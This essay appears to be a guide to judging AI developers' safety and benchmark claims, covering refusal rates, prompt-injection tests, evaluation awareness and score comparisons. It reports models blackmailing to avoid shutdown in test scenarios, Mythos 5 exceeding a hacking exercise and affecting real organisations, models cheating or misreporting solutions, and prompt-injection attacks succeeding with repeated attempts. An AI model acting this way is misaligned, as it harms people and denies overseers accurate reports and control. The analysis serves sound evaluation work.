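A small improvement over the previous model is also reassuring only if that model was well below the threshold. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 placed the model below the CB-2 threshold but called the judgement much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1's gains as modest and Opus 5.5 as only modestly different, and Mowshowitz calls Mythos 5.2 a modest improvement. Because it was unclear how far Mythos 5 was below the threshold, several modest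 gains could together be enough to cross it. The threshold itself can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among its recent policy changes, so "below the threshold" may not mean the same thing before and after the update.

A numerical threshold is easier to dispute. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 didn't dramatically speed up AI research, partly because it saw no sustained doubling of its own pace that it could attribute to AI. METR later estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz cites this estimate in rejecting Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 is below the threshold for AI research. Outsiders can't dispute Anthropic's decisions about biology in the same way until it says what result would count as crossing the threshold.

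Readers should also check what outside testers were asked to do. Anthropic says that external testing of Opus 5.5 produced findings consistent with its judgement about AI research, which readers could mistake for the result of an independent audit. METR (2026), whose summary is in the same system card, had ten working days of access, used five tasks and said that it was not trying to verify compliance with any Anthropic threshold. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) wrote that it was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, which is easier to defend than saying that the model cannot do so.

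## Judging claims that a model behaves safely

A model with a dangerous ability can still be safe to release if it reliably declines to use that ability. Developers support claims that a model is reliable in this way with refusal rates, or with reports that testers saw no misconduct. Both describe the model's behaviour under test, which can be very different from its behaviour elsewhere.

### What a 99% refusal rate covers

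"Claude Fable 5.1 handles more than 99% of harmful requests safely" would be an accurate headline, because in September 2026 Anthropic reported a rate of 99.5% for single messages on claude.ai, its chat service. Other companies build on the model through the API, which doesn't include claude.ai's standing instructions. Without those instructions, the rate was 94.7%, so the model failed about eleven times as often.

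The 99.5% is the share of harmful prompts to which the model gave an answer that didn't help with the harm, so it counts steering the user somewhere safer as a success, as well as refusing. Many of the answers Anthropic marked as failures discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail, and a more lenient grader would have reported a higher rate for the same answers. A model that refused everything would score 100%, so readers also need the refusal rate on harmless requests. For Fable 5.1, that was 0.34% on claude.ai and zero on the API.

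The prompts came in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, but not Spanish. An average across languages can hide a weak result in one of them. If each language had the same number of prompts, a model could score 99.5% overall while failing 3.3% of the time in Hindi and never in the other six.

Whether the test uses one message or a whole conversation can matter much more. In Anthropic's conversation tests, another Claude model plays a user who gradually steers the conversation towards something harmful, and the tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout. The table shows how often the same underlying model passed.

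| Test | API, no standing instructions | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Single messages, all harmful topics | 94.7% | 99.5% |
| Single messages, suicide and self-harm | 99.3% | 100% |
| Conversations, suicide and self-harm | 60% | 94% |
| Single messages, child safety | 99.9% | 99.98% |
| Conversations, child safety | 84% | 100% |
| Conversations, elections | 90% | 88% |

The extra chances to make a mistake in a conversation are unlikely to explain the whole drop from 99.3% to 60%. A model that handled 99.3% of messages well would get through 20 in a row without a mistake 87% of the time. The conversations were probably harder than the single messages, and the model's judgement also weakened as they went on. Anthropic's reviewers found that it sometimes helped before establishing what the user intended, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. The 60% figure has a margin of 14 points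 either way, and the two kinds of test have different scoring rules.

The model refused even less often when it worked as an agent. It refused 90.3% of malicious requests as a coding agent and 85.7% when it operated a computer through the screen or command line.

Anthropic ran all these tests without the filters and monitoring that it adds to its products, so its customers should see lower failure rates than those in the tests.

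### One attempt, fifteen attempts, two hundred

The number of attempts matters most when somebody is deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. One such threat is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read, hoping that the agent will obey them instead of its user. The security company Gray Swan tested this with a fixed collection of attacks that people had devised against other models. Anthropic reports how often at least one attack worked:

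| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The claim "Fable 5.1 resists 99.9% of attacks" is true if each attacker tries only once. With 15 tries, attackers succeed 1.0% of the time instead of 0.1%, a tenfold increase that is easy to miss when the figures are reported as 99% and 99.9% resistance. The gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 also grows, from 0.3 percentage points after one try to 3.8 after 15. The 1.0% is an average over several kinds of work. When the agent operated a computer through its screen, attackers with 15 tries succeeded 4.1% of the time.

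Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security, so it also publishes results against an attacker that adapts. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets, and then gave it 200 attempts at Fable 5.1 in each scenario. With Anthropic's prompt injection filters on, about 2% of the attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 18 of the 40 scenarios. "Blocks 98% of attacks" and "attackers get through in 45% of scenarios" are both accurate. If all the scenarios had been equally vulnerable, 200 attempts at each would have broken about 39 of them by the pass@k formula, so the successes must have clustered in the weaker ones.

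Without the filters, the attacker broke 31 scenarios. A different safeguard, which detects hacking, had sent 95% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was against that model. None of the attacks succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. That result is encouraging for Fable 5.1, but customers may get answers from either model.

Anthropic considers this test harsher than real life, because real attackers don't know exactly what they are attacking and risk detection with each attempt. That is a fair reason not to treat 45% as a forecast. But Gray Swan has since trained a stronger attacker, which got through in 36 of the 40 scenarios with the filters on, so the result depends on the attacker's skill as well as persistence.

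VentureBeat pointed out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 gave prompt injection scores but didn't show how they changed over repeated attempts. Without the number of attempts, readers can't tell whether a safety claim applies to a careless user or a determined attacker.

### No failures in 1,000 conversations

Testing a model 1,000 times without seeing it misbehave does not prove that it never will. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three to work out how much such a result can rule out.

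Suppose the model fails with probability p in each conversation, and the conversations are independent. The chance that it gets through one conversation without failing is 1 − p, so the chance that it gets through n of them is

(1 − p)^n

If p is large, a clean record is very unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the one for which

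(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

With no failures in 1,000 conversations, the failure rate could be as high as 3/1,000, or 0.3%. At that rate, ten million similar conversations would produce 30,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, because 0.3% is an upper limit. A single failure in the 1,000 would raise that limit to about 0.47%.

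Low ceilings are expensive. A developer who wants to rule out more than 100 failures in ten million conversations needs about 300,000 clean tests.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent, and they often aren't. Anthropic's new test of whether a model will help with covert influence campaigns has 16 scenarios, each used to generate ten conversations. If a model passed all 160 and the conversations were fully independent, the ceiling would be about 1.9%. But if conversations from the same scenario always turned out the same way, the developer would have only 16 independent tests, and the ceiling would be about 17%. The ceiling also doubles if the grader catches only half of the failures.

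In its browser test of Fable 5.1, Anthropic built 110 scenarios, allowed ten attack attempts in each, and recorded no successes with its strongest safeguards on. Dividing three by the 110 scenarios gives a ceiling of 2.7% on the success rate. This is safer than dividing by all 1,100 attempts, which gives 0.3%, because repeated attempts in one scenario are not independent.

Even the 2.7% holds only for attacks and scenarios like the ones in the test. Anthropic developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then reused them on Fable 5.1. Attacks developed against Fable 5.1 itself might succeed more often, and repeating the old attacks would not show whether they do.

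The same limitation applies to ordinary conversations. The derivation treats every conversation as a random draw from one population, so the ceiling applies only to that population. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 short conversations and finds no failures, but one in ten of its users' conversations is long. The test puts no limit on failures in the long conversations, so the ceiling for all conversations is a little over 10%, or about a million failures in ten million conversations. Nobody would expect the true rate to be that high, but establishing a lower ceiling requires evidence about long conversations, and the self-harm results show how much worse models can behave in them.

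### What Anthropic's audit missed

When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it said the model's level of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users or helping them do harm, "was low" in an automated assessment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in the AISI hacking incident mentioned earlier, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

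Both findings can be true. AISI had switched off the model's hacking safeguards and given it internet access, so the rate of 9 in 43 doesn't show how often Mythos 5 misbehaves for an ordinary customer. But "low" described the result of Anthropic's automated assessment, and readers would have taken it to describe the model itself.

Anthropic partly accepted this. In September it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and acknowledged that its own evaluations had missed the recent incidents, which outside testers caught. Its automated audit had limited coverage of very long tasks and of several agents working together. It also said that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of tests to characterise, as the rule of three implies.

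The Norwegian research institute Simula had already argued, in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that the June system card led with a reassuring headline and gave little prominence to declines in safety. One example was AISI's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research tasks. That finding deserved more prominence, but "seven times" also needs context, because it could mean a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%.

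### Training on cases like the test

A good score means less if the developer trained the model on cases that resemble the test. In 2025, Anthropic put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas, and some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour away.

Researchers began with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of runs on average across three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime. They generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in them. Misconduct fell only to 15%. It fell to 3% when the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this material.

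Training that reduced misconduct from 22% to 1% in one evaluation did not reduce it in separate automated audits, which used different situations. A press release could have reported only the first result. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much less common.

The researchers got better results by training the model on conversations they had written, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. These conversations look very different from the tests, because the model has no dilemma of its own and takes no action. They reduced misconduct on the three tests as much as the lookalike dilemmas had, with about 1/28 as much text, and the model also did better on an older version of the separate audit. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped the step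 in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, misconduct was 19%.

The researchers ran these experiments on older models, and the audits are also tests. Elsewhere, Anthropic describes evaluations like its Petri audits as only proxies for real-world misbehaviour. But improvement on a test very different from the model's training cases is much better evidence of safe behaviour than improvement on similar cases.

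Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on the blackmail test. A longer paper by Kutasov and colleagues, with almost the same title, discloses that Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on dilemmas resembling the test, so their scores may not reflect how they behave in other situations. The paper also reports that Sonnet 4.5, despite a blackmail rate near zero, misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5 and later models did.

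The later models didn't train on those dilemmas, so their perfect scores are stronger evidence that they behave safely. Their training data may still have included descriptions of the blackmail test, which has been public since 2025. A developer can help readers by stating how the tests relate to the training. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said that, except where marked, its alignment tests shared no prompts, tooling or detailed scenario designs with the training.

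### When a model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the figures for three earlier models as 36%, 35% and 32%.

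To get these figures, an investigator with tools for examining the model's internal workings reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means no sign of awareness. A score from 2 to 5 means the evidence is weak or the awareness isn't connected to anything the model did. A score of 6 or more means the investigator's readings connect the awareness to a specific choice or action. The 43% includes only transcripts that scored 6 or more.

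The 43% counts only the tests in which the model made a choice because it recognised that it was being tested. It may have recognised more tests without acting on them. The figure also doesn't show how often the model behaved better than usual, since the choice could have been small or could have made its behaviour worse.

The main criticism, from cheema, is that the card offers little or no estimate of how much awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. Readers know that the audit is less reliable than it looks, but without that estimate they can't correct for it.

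One way to measure how a model's behaviour changes when it is told it is being tested is to run the same task with and without that information. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, using a task that gave the model an opportunity to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%.

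As a rough illustration, if awareness had an effect that large throughout Anthropic's audit but was absent in real use, the audit would have found misconduct at only about two-thirds of the true rate. The experiment used one environment and took a couple of days, and its author calls the results very tentative. The added line may also have worked partly as a reminder to behave well.

The same investigation shows how easily a quick check can support a misleadingly reassuring result. Fable 5.2 cheated in almost none of the environments in peralice's wider benchmark, and the few runs marked as cheating looked at first like grading errors. A closer look showed that the model had misreported its solutions, giving numbers slightly different from the ones in its code.

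Test awareness doesn't always make a model behave better. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) notes that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if the request appears to have no real consequences. In that case the test would make the model look more dangerous than it is.

Other developers' models have the same problem. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, found that several Chinese models detect safety tests and adjust their answers. Neo Research gave one of them, Kimi K2.6, a score of 60% for evaluation awareness. This score isn't comparable to Anthropic's 43%, because the two come from different tests.

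*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* reviews possible remedies, including making tests more like real use, keeping information about tests out of the training data, and suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested. It argues that without such measures, this awareness undermines the conclusions people draw from tests. That seems right for claims about how a model will behave, but evaluation awareness matters less for capability claims, since one real success can establish that a model has a capability.

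### Scenarios built to tempt a model

Tests can also make misconduct look far more common than it is. In the 2025 blackmail experiments, researchers wrote a story in which Claude Opus 4 faced being shut down and could use blackmail to prevent it. The model did so up to 96% of the time. The headline "AI model blackmails its users 96% of the time" would grossly distort this result, because the figure applies only to that story.

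Shortly after those experiments, *Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI (2025), criticised research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of goals that developers didn't intend. The paper compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see.

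Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in the AI studies: they rely on striking anecdotes, use too few control conditions, lack a clear theory of what would count as scheming, and use language that assumes human motives. In one study, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and that nothing else mattered, then gave it an opportunity to disable the system overseeing it. A model that does so may be scheming, or it may be following a badly written instruction. Running the same scenario without the extreme wording would help distinguish the two. For blackmail, the equivalent control is a scenario in which nobody plans to shut the model down.

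Anthropic's later work supports part of the criticism. In a related test about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved substantially more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and drew on how fiction portrays AIs. A misbehavior rate that changes this much with a character's name can't be a fixed property of the model.

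The best defence of these tests is that they show what is possible, not how often it happens. One well-documented case of a model committing blackmail without being told to is enough to refute the claim that it never would. The blackmail tests also exposed a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat and hardly covered models acting as agents with tools. Kutasov and colleagues traced the behaviour largely to this gap. Summerfield and colleagues say they want better methods because they take the danger seriously.

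I think this defence works, but only if the 96% isn't treated as a measure of risk. Measuring how often models misbehave requires a sample of ordinary work. Anthropic's monitoring of its own internal use comes closer to that, though it includes some test transcripts and can count only what the monitors detect. It found that Fable 5.1 got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, usually to finish a user's task. That rate can't be compared directly with the 96%, because it covers a different model and much milder misconduct than blackmail. Even a rate just under 0.01% would mean nearly 1,000 cases in ten million responses.

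## Comparing scores from different tests

A comparison between two models is fair when the tests differed only in the model, or when the other differences are too small to matter. That is rare when each developer tests its own model, even on the same benchmark. Five checks help, in this order:

1. **Benchmark version.** Did both tests use the same tasks and scoring?
2. **Scaffold.** Did both models work with the same software around them?
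3. **Effort setting.** At what setting did each model run?
4. **Model version.** Which version did the testers use, and can customers get it?
5. **Source.** Who ran each test, and when?

If the tasks differ, the other four checks hardly matter.

### Same name, different tasks

Benchmark makers often repair faulty tasks after release, and models can score much higher on the repaired version. Princeton's *Provider*, a results page for Google's models, reports scores on τ-bench's airline customer-service tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.8% on the original tasks and 71.8% on the repaired ones. The newer Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 58.8% on the original tasks. Comparing that score with the older model's 71.8% makes the newer model look 13 points worse, although it scored 6 points higher on the original tasks.

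Sometimes the version number is enough to show that two scores aren't comparable. Claude Opus 5 scores 86.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in the table on Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* page, and 52.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1. The two versions have different tasks, so a "Terminal-Bench" score in a headline is close to useless without the version number.

OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 long computer-use tasks, is harder to untangle. In early September 2026, three companies published three different scores for Opus 5 under that one name:

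- Anthropic gave 75.4%, after correcting some task set-ups and grading scripts.
- OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gave 70.2%, using the official settings and only the tasks that work without internet access.
- Meta gave 68.3%.

All three scores include partial credit. If a task counts only when every part is right, Anthropic's figure drops to 39.6% and Meta's to 31.4%. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the offline tasks, which is higher than Opus 5's score in OpenAI's table but almost 3 points lower than the 75.4% Anthropic reported for Opus 5. OpenAI explained the difference in a footnote. According to Marie, Google copied Anthropic's figure into its own table.

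Scoring can differ too, especially when another AI model does the grading. Anthropic cites a finding from DRACO's makers that changing the grader on this benchmark of research reports can move scores by 10–25 points without changing the systems' ranking. A ranking from one grader may therefore be sound even though its scores can't be compared with another grader's.

### What the scaffold adds

Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight Chinese model. On Vals AI's list for the same benchmark, the top three models were less than one point apart. Marie recalls that the makers of the SWE-agent scaffold had earlier raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points without changing the model.

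A scaffold provides tools and memory, and it may also control the format of the material the model receives. OfficeQA Pro asks 133 questions about old US Treasury documents. Databricks, which made the benchmark, gave Fable 5 the pages as images, and the model scored 57.9%. Anthropic gave the extracted text to Mythos 5, which is the same model with fewer safeguards, and it scored 67.1%. Most of the 9-point difference probably comes from the format, since Anthropic reports that every model does substantially worse when it has to read the raw documents.

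A few sentences of instructions can make two models' scores on the same test hard to compare. FrontierCode tests whether a model can write changes that a software project could accept without editing, and it fails any change that goes beyond the task. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 lost points by adding small things nobody had asked for, such as a comment in a neighbouring file. Telling the model to be brief helped, but Anthropic published the scores without that instruction. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to avoid unrelated cleanup. It says the wording resembles what its Codex product uses and wasn't optimised for the test. Astra scored 64.5% and Fable 5.1 63.6%. Because the models were given different instructions, Astra's 0.9-point lead doesn't show which one writes better code.

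One remedy is to run every model in the same simple scaffold, which Epoch AI considers usually good enough for comparing models. A shared scaffold won't show the best that each model can do, but tuning one for each model risks fitting it to the test. Someone buying a coding agent, however, gets the scaffold along with the model, so the right comparison for them is between Claude Code running Fable and Codex running Astra. Any difference in those scores may come partly from the scaffolds.

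Better benchmark design also helps. Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows more time and, for some tasks, more memory. Anthropic found that the choice of scaffold mattered less with these changes, and it expects the hardware effects described earlier to matter less too.

### Effort settings

Developers sell the same model at several effort settings and differ in which scores they report. Anthropic mostly reports scores at maximum effort, whereas OpenAI reports the best score at any setting. Maximum effort usually gives the best score, but on FrontierCode, Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort because it made more unrequested changes at higher settings. Picking the best of several settings also favours lucky results, just as picking the best of 50 prompts does.

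The same benchmark can support different accurate claims, depending on the effort settings being compared. Cursor, which makes a code editor, ran its own benchmark on several models. At maximum effort, Fable 5.1 scored 73.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.2%, a lead of about 6 points for Fable. At medium effort, Fable 5.1 scored 68.0%, about the same as Sol at maximum effort, and cost 38% less per task ($3.53 against $5.69).

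A larger gap, on ARC-AGI-3, comes from runs that differed in both effort and scaffold. This benchmark puts models into unfamiliar games and measures how efficiently they learn the rules. OpenAI's table gives GPT-6 Astra 99.9%, Opus 5 30.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* had already reported the two lower scores, with Opus 5 running at high effort and Sol at maximum. OpenAI ran Astra in its own scaffold and changed two settings to better match real use. Sol's score is the one already published, so Sol probably didn't get those changes. The 92-point gap between Astra and Sol can't be credited to the model alone until somebody runs both in the same scaffold. Astra may well still be far better at these games, and Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, called it the best model the foundation had tested.

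### The model tested and the model people get

In April 2025, Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick with a score that put it second on LMArena, a site where people choose between answers from two anonymous models. The score came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. The version people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, so the claim was accurate, but few readers would have guessed that the difference was so large.

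*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before the launch, and that developers could choose which results to publish. If all 27 were equally good, luck alone would make the top score about two standard errors too high. LMArena disputed parts of the paper.

Meta's September 2026 launch had a milder version of the same problem. Its best scores for Muse Spark 1.3 came from a "max reasoning" setting that it was still holding back for safety testing, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding*. IntuitionLabs reports that Meta has since released that setting, so customers can now use what was tested, though they couldn't in the first week of September.

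A developer can also change what customers get without changing the model itself. Fable 5 came back online on 1 July 2026 with a safety filter that Anthropic had added as a condition of its return. Its score on one debugging benchmark fell from 86.2 to 25.9, and people complained online that the model had got worse. Saxton (2026), in *Judge the whole stack, not the model card*, explains that the filter sent anything that looked related to security to a different model, and the benchmark scored every rerouted task as zero. Only three of the 12 tasks reached Fable 5. If the tasks counted equally, full marks on those three would give a score of 25, so the model seems to have done almost perfectly on them.

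Saxton's account is a personal blog post that relies on a story in Decrypt, a news site, so the exact figures need some caution, but the mechanism is well established. Anthropic discloses that Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored zero on OSWorld 2.0 tasks that triggered their safeguards, and that Fable 5 also scored zero on such tasks in AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and the less restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%.

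The low score came from counting substitute answers as failures, as with Fable 5's refusals on Humanity's Last Exam. A programmer in July needed a test that graded every answer returned, including substitutes.

The gap between Fable and Mythos also affects comparisons with rival models. GPT-6 Astra's 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is 2 points above Fable 5.1 and 3 points below Mythos 5.1. OpenAI compares Astra with Fable on this benchmark, which makes sense for the general public. OpenAI states in a footnote that the scores listed under Fable in two other rows of its tables come from Mythos.

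An open-weight model's score also depends on which company hosts it. Epoch AI ran the same open models through different hosts, and every model's scores varied. Some hosts cut answers short or returned errors. On one route, the effort setting never reached the host, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one.

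### Four launches in one week

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta announced new models in the first week of September 2026, as Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) notes. All four published scores on DeepSWE, which has 113 long programming tasks written from scratch so that models won't have seen the answers.

| Model | DeepSWE score | Conditions known |
|---|---|---|
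| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | average of five runs |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.7% | public leaderboard lists 74% at high effort |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | best score at any effort setting |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 75.4% | maximum effort, same scaffold as the leaderboard |

Each task is worth about 0.9 points, so Muse Spark leads Astra by only a task and a half. *MiniMax-M3 on DeepSWE*, by entrpi, reprints a copy of the leaderboard that covers slightly older models and gives the strong ones margins of error of 4 or 5 points either way. With margins that size, the difference between two scores has a margin of about 6 or 7 points. The top three scores are therefore too close to tell apart, and only Muse Spark's 8-point lead over Fable 5.1 is clearly more than chance.

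Even that lead may not reflect a difference in skill. Anthropic says that many of the hidden tests fit only one reference solution, and that Fable 5.1 failed some tasks because it did more than they required, such as rejecting invalid inputs. Epoch AI says the tests check what a program does, not how it is written. They could both be right, because rejecting an input is part of what a program does. But Anthropic has an interest in explaining away a low score, and it doesn't say how many tasks were affected.

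The companies took their rivals' scores from several sources. Meta ran Muse Spark itself and took the other DeepSWE scores from the public leaderboard, according to Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026). Meta used the leaderboard's scaffold, which makes its comparison fairer than most, but the leaderboard did not yet list Muse Spark on 4 September. Google also took rivals' DeepSWE scores from the leaderboard and used the developers' own figures for most other benchmarks, Marie reports. The 67.4% that OpenAI reports for Fable 5.1 matches Anthropic's figure.

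Small differences between companies' tables can reverse a ranking. On DeepSWE, Opus 5 leads Gemini 3.8 Flash by 74.0% to 73.7% in Google's table, as reproduced by Vellum, but Gemini leads by 73.8% to 73.7% in OpenAI's table. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* claims a win over "most larger frontier models", which is consistent with either table.

Tables also change after publication. Marie recorded that OpenAI's table listed Fable 5 at 42.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which was Anthropic's own figure. OpenAI's page now lists 44.5%, which matches the public leaderboard. Anyone who quotes such a table should note the date.

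Marie argues that reusing a published score is fine if the conditions match. But a company may test its new model with the latest scaffold and the highest setting, then compare it with older or less favourable results for rival models. Companies can guard against this. For an earlier model, Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* describes a policy of reporting the better of a rival's published score and Meta's own result for the rival's model, at least outside coding and agent benchmarks.

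### Two scores for Opus 5

The most striking mismatch that week was on AutomationBench, where Anthropic gives Opus 5 a score of 26.9% and Meta gives it 50.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol shows the same pattern, with 19.6% in Anthropic's table and 46.7% in Meta's, so the two companies probably used different tasks or scoring, and a mistake in how one of them ran Opus 5 is unlikely to explain the gap. Anthropic's figure comes from the leaderboard's private tasks. Meta may have used public ones, but Meta gives no method beside its score.

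A model that appears in both tables can help with the comparison. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 49.6% in Meta's table, 0.7 points behind Opus 5, while GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% in OpenAI's, 14.5 points ahead of Opus 5. Astra is therefore probably the better of the two on this kind of work, even though its score is about 8 points lower. The method is rough because the gap between two models can change with the tasks, so I would trust it only for the direction of a large difference.

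An even better comparison uses scores from one organisation that tested all the models. On Artificial Analysis' index of many benchmarks, Fable 5.1 scored 65.7, Opus 5 63.1, GPT-6 Astra 61.2 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 58.7. TechRepublic reported that the version of Muse Spark 1.3 available to customers at launch scored 61. Fable 5.1 ranked first on this index, although it came last of the four new models on DeepSWE. The index covers much more than programming, so it doesn't refute the DeepSWE result, but it is a sounder basis for a general claim. OpenAI published most of these index scores in the announcement where it called Astra the "world's most intelligent" model.

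### How often developers' own scores hold up

None of this means that developers inflate their results. Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the published score on GPQA Diamond, the set of 198 science questions, with its own. The largest difference was 2.8 points, for Llama 4 Maverick, and none of the differences was statistically significant. GPT-5, for example, had a published score of 85.7% and scored 84.5% in Epoch AI's runs.

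The comparison has limits. With standard errors of 2 to 3 points, it could easily have missed an exaggeration of 3 or 4 points. GPQA Diamond is also a simple test to run, with no agent scaffold. Even on this test, there are exceptions. Anthropic claimed 65% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, but Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings, which it couldn't identify because testers often don't publish them.

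Scores on agent benchmarks can also agree when the set-ups match. Anthropic scored Opus 5 at 52.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and the public leaderboard, which used the same scaffold, listed it at 51.8%. On Toolathlon, which tests how well models use many different apps, Anthropic's scores for two models were about 3 points above the leaderboard's. Anthropic traced the difference to runs in which the leaderboard's scaffold produced nothing, which the leaderboard counted as failures.

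Other gaps remain unexplained. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* reports that the model scored 90.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. IntuitionLabs, citing a benchmark tracker, reports that Vals AI got 81.3%. A gap that large is a reason to ask which scaffold each test used before suspecting anyone of cheating.

### Comparing models with people

Claims that AI beats people depend on a human baseline, meaning people's performance on the same test. But people usually take the test under different conditions from the model.

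In 2025, Microsoft announced that its AI system had diagnosed difficult cases more than four times as accurately as experienced doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which turned 304 published cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into exercises. Each exercise begins with a short description of the patient, and the doctor or AI then asks questions, orders tests and gives a diagnosis. Microsoft's system, built around OpenAI's o3, was correct up to 85.5% of the time, while the 21 doctors averaged 20%.

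The doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks, search engines or AI tools. Microsoft disclosed this and said it wanted a fair comparison with unaided human performance. Banning searches also prevented doctors from finding the published case and its answer. But the AI system had help from a scaffold, which made the model play a panel of doctors with different roles, while each real doctor worked alone. The doctors were also generalists, who would normally refer cases like these to a specialist.

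The result supports a narrower claim, that the system beat generalists who worked alone and from memory on hard published cases. That is still impressive, and a gap of 65 points might remain if the doctors had their usual aids. The study didn't test that, and it didn't include the routine complaints that fill most of a generalist's day.

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and published a checklist for them in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*. They want researchers to report, among other things, who the people were, how they were recruited, and whether they had the same questions, instructions and tools as the model. Time, training and pay also matter, because a model can more easily outscore volunteers who are bored. By these standards, the main weaknesses of Microsoft's study concern the participants' tools and specialism.

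It also matters what a score measures. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels, which Kamradt described as effectively human parity on the benchmark. The baseline counts how many actions a player needs, so beating it doesn't show whether the model was faster or cheaper than a person.

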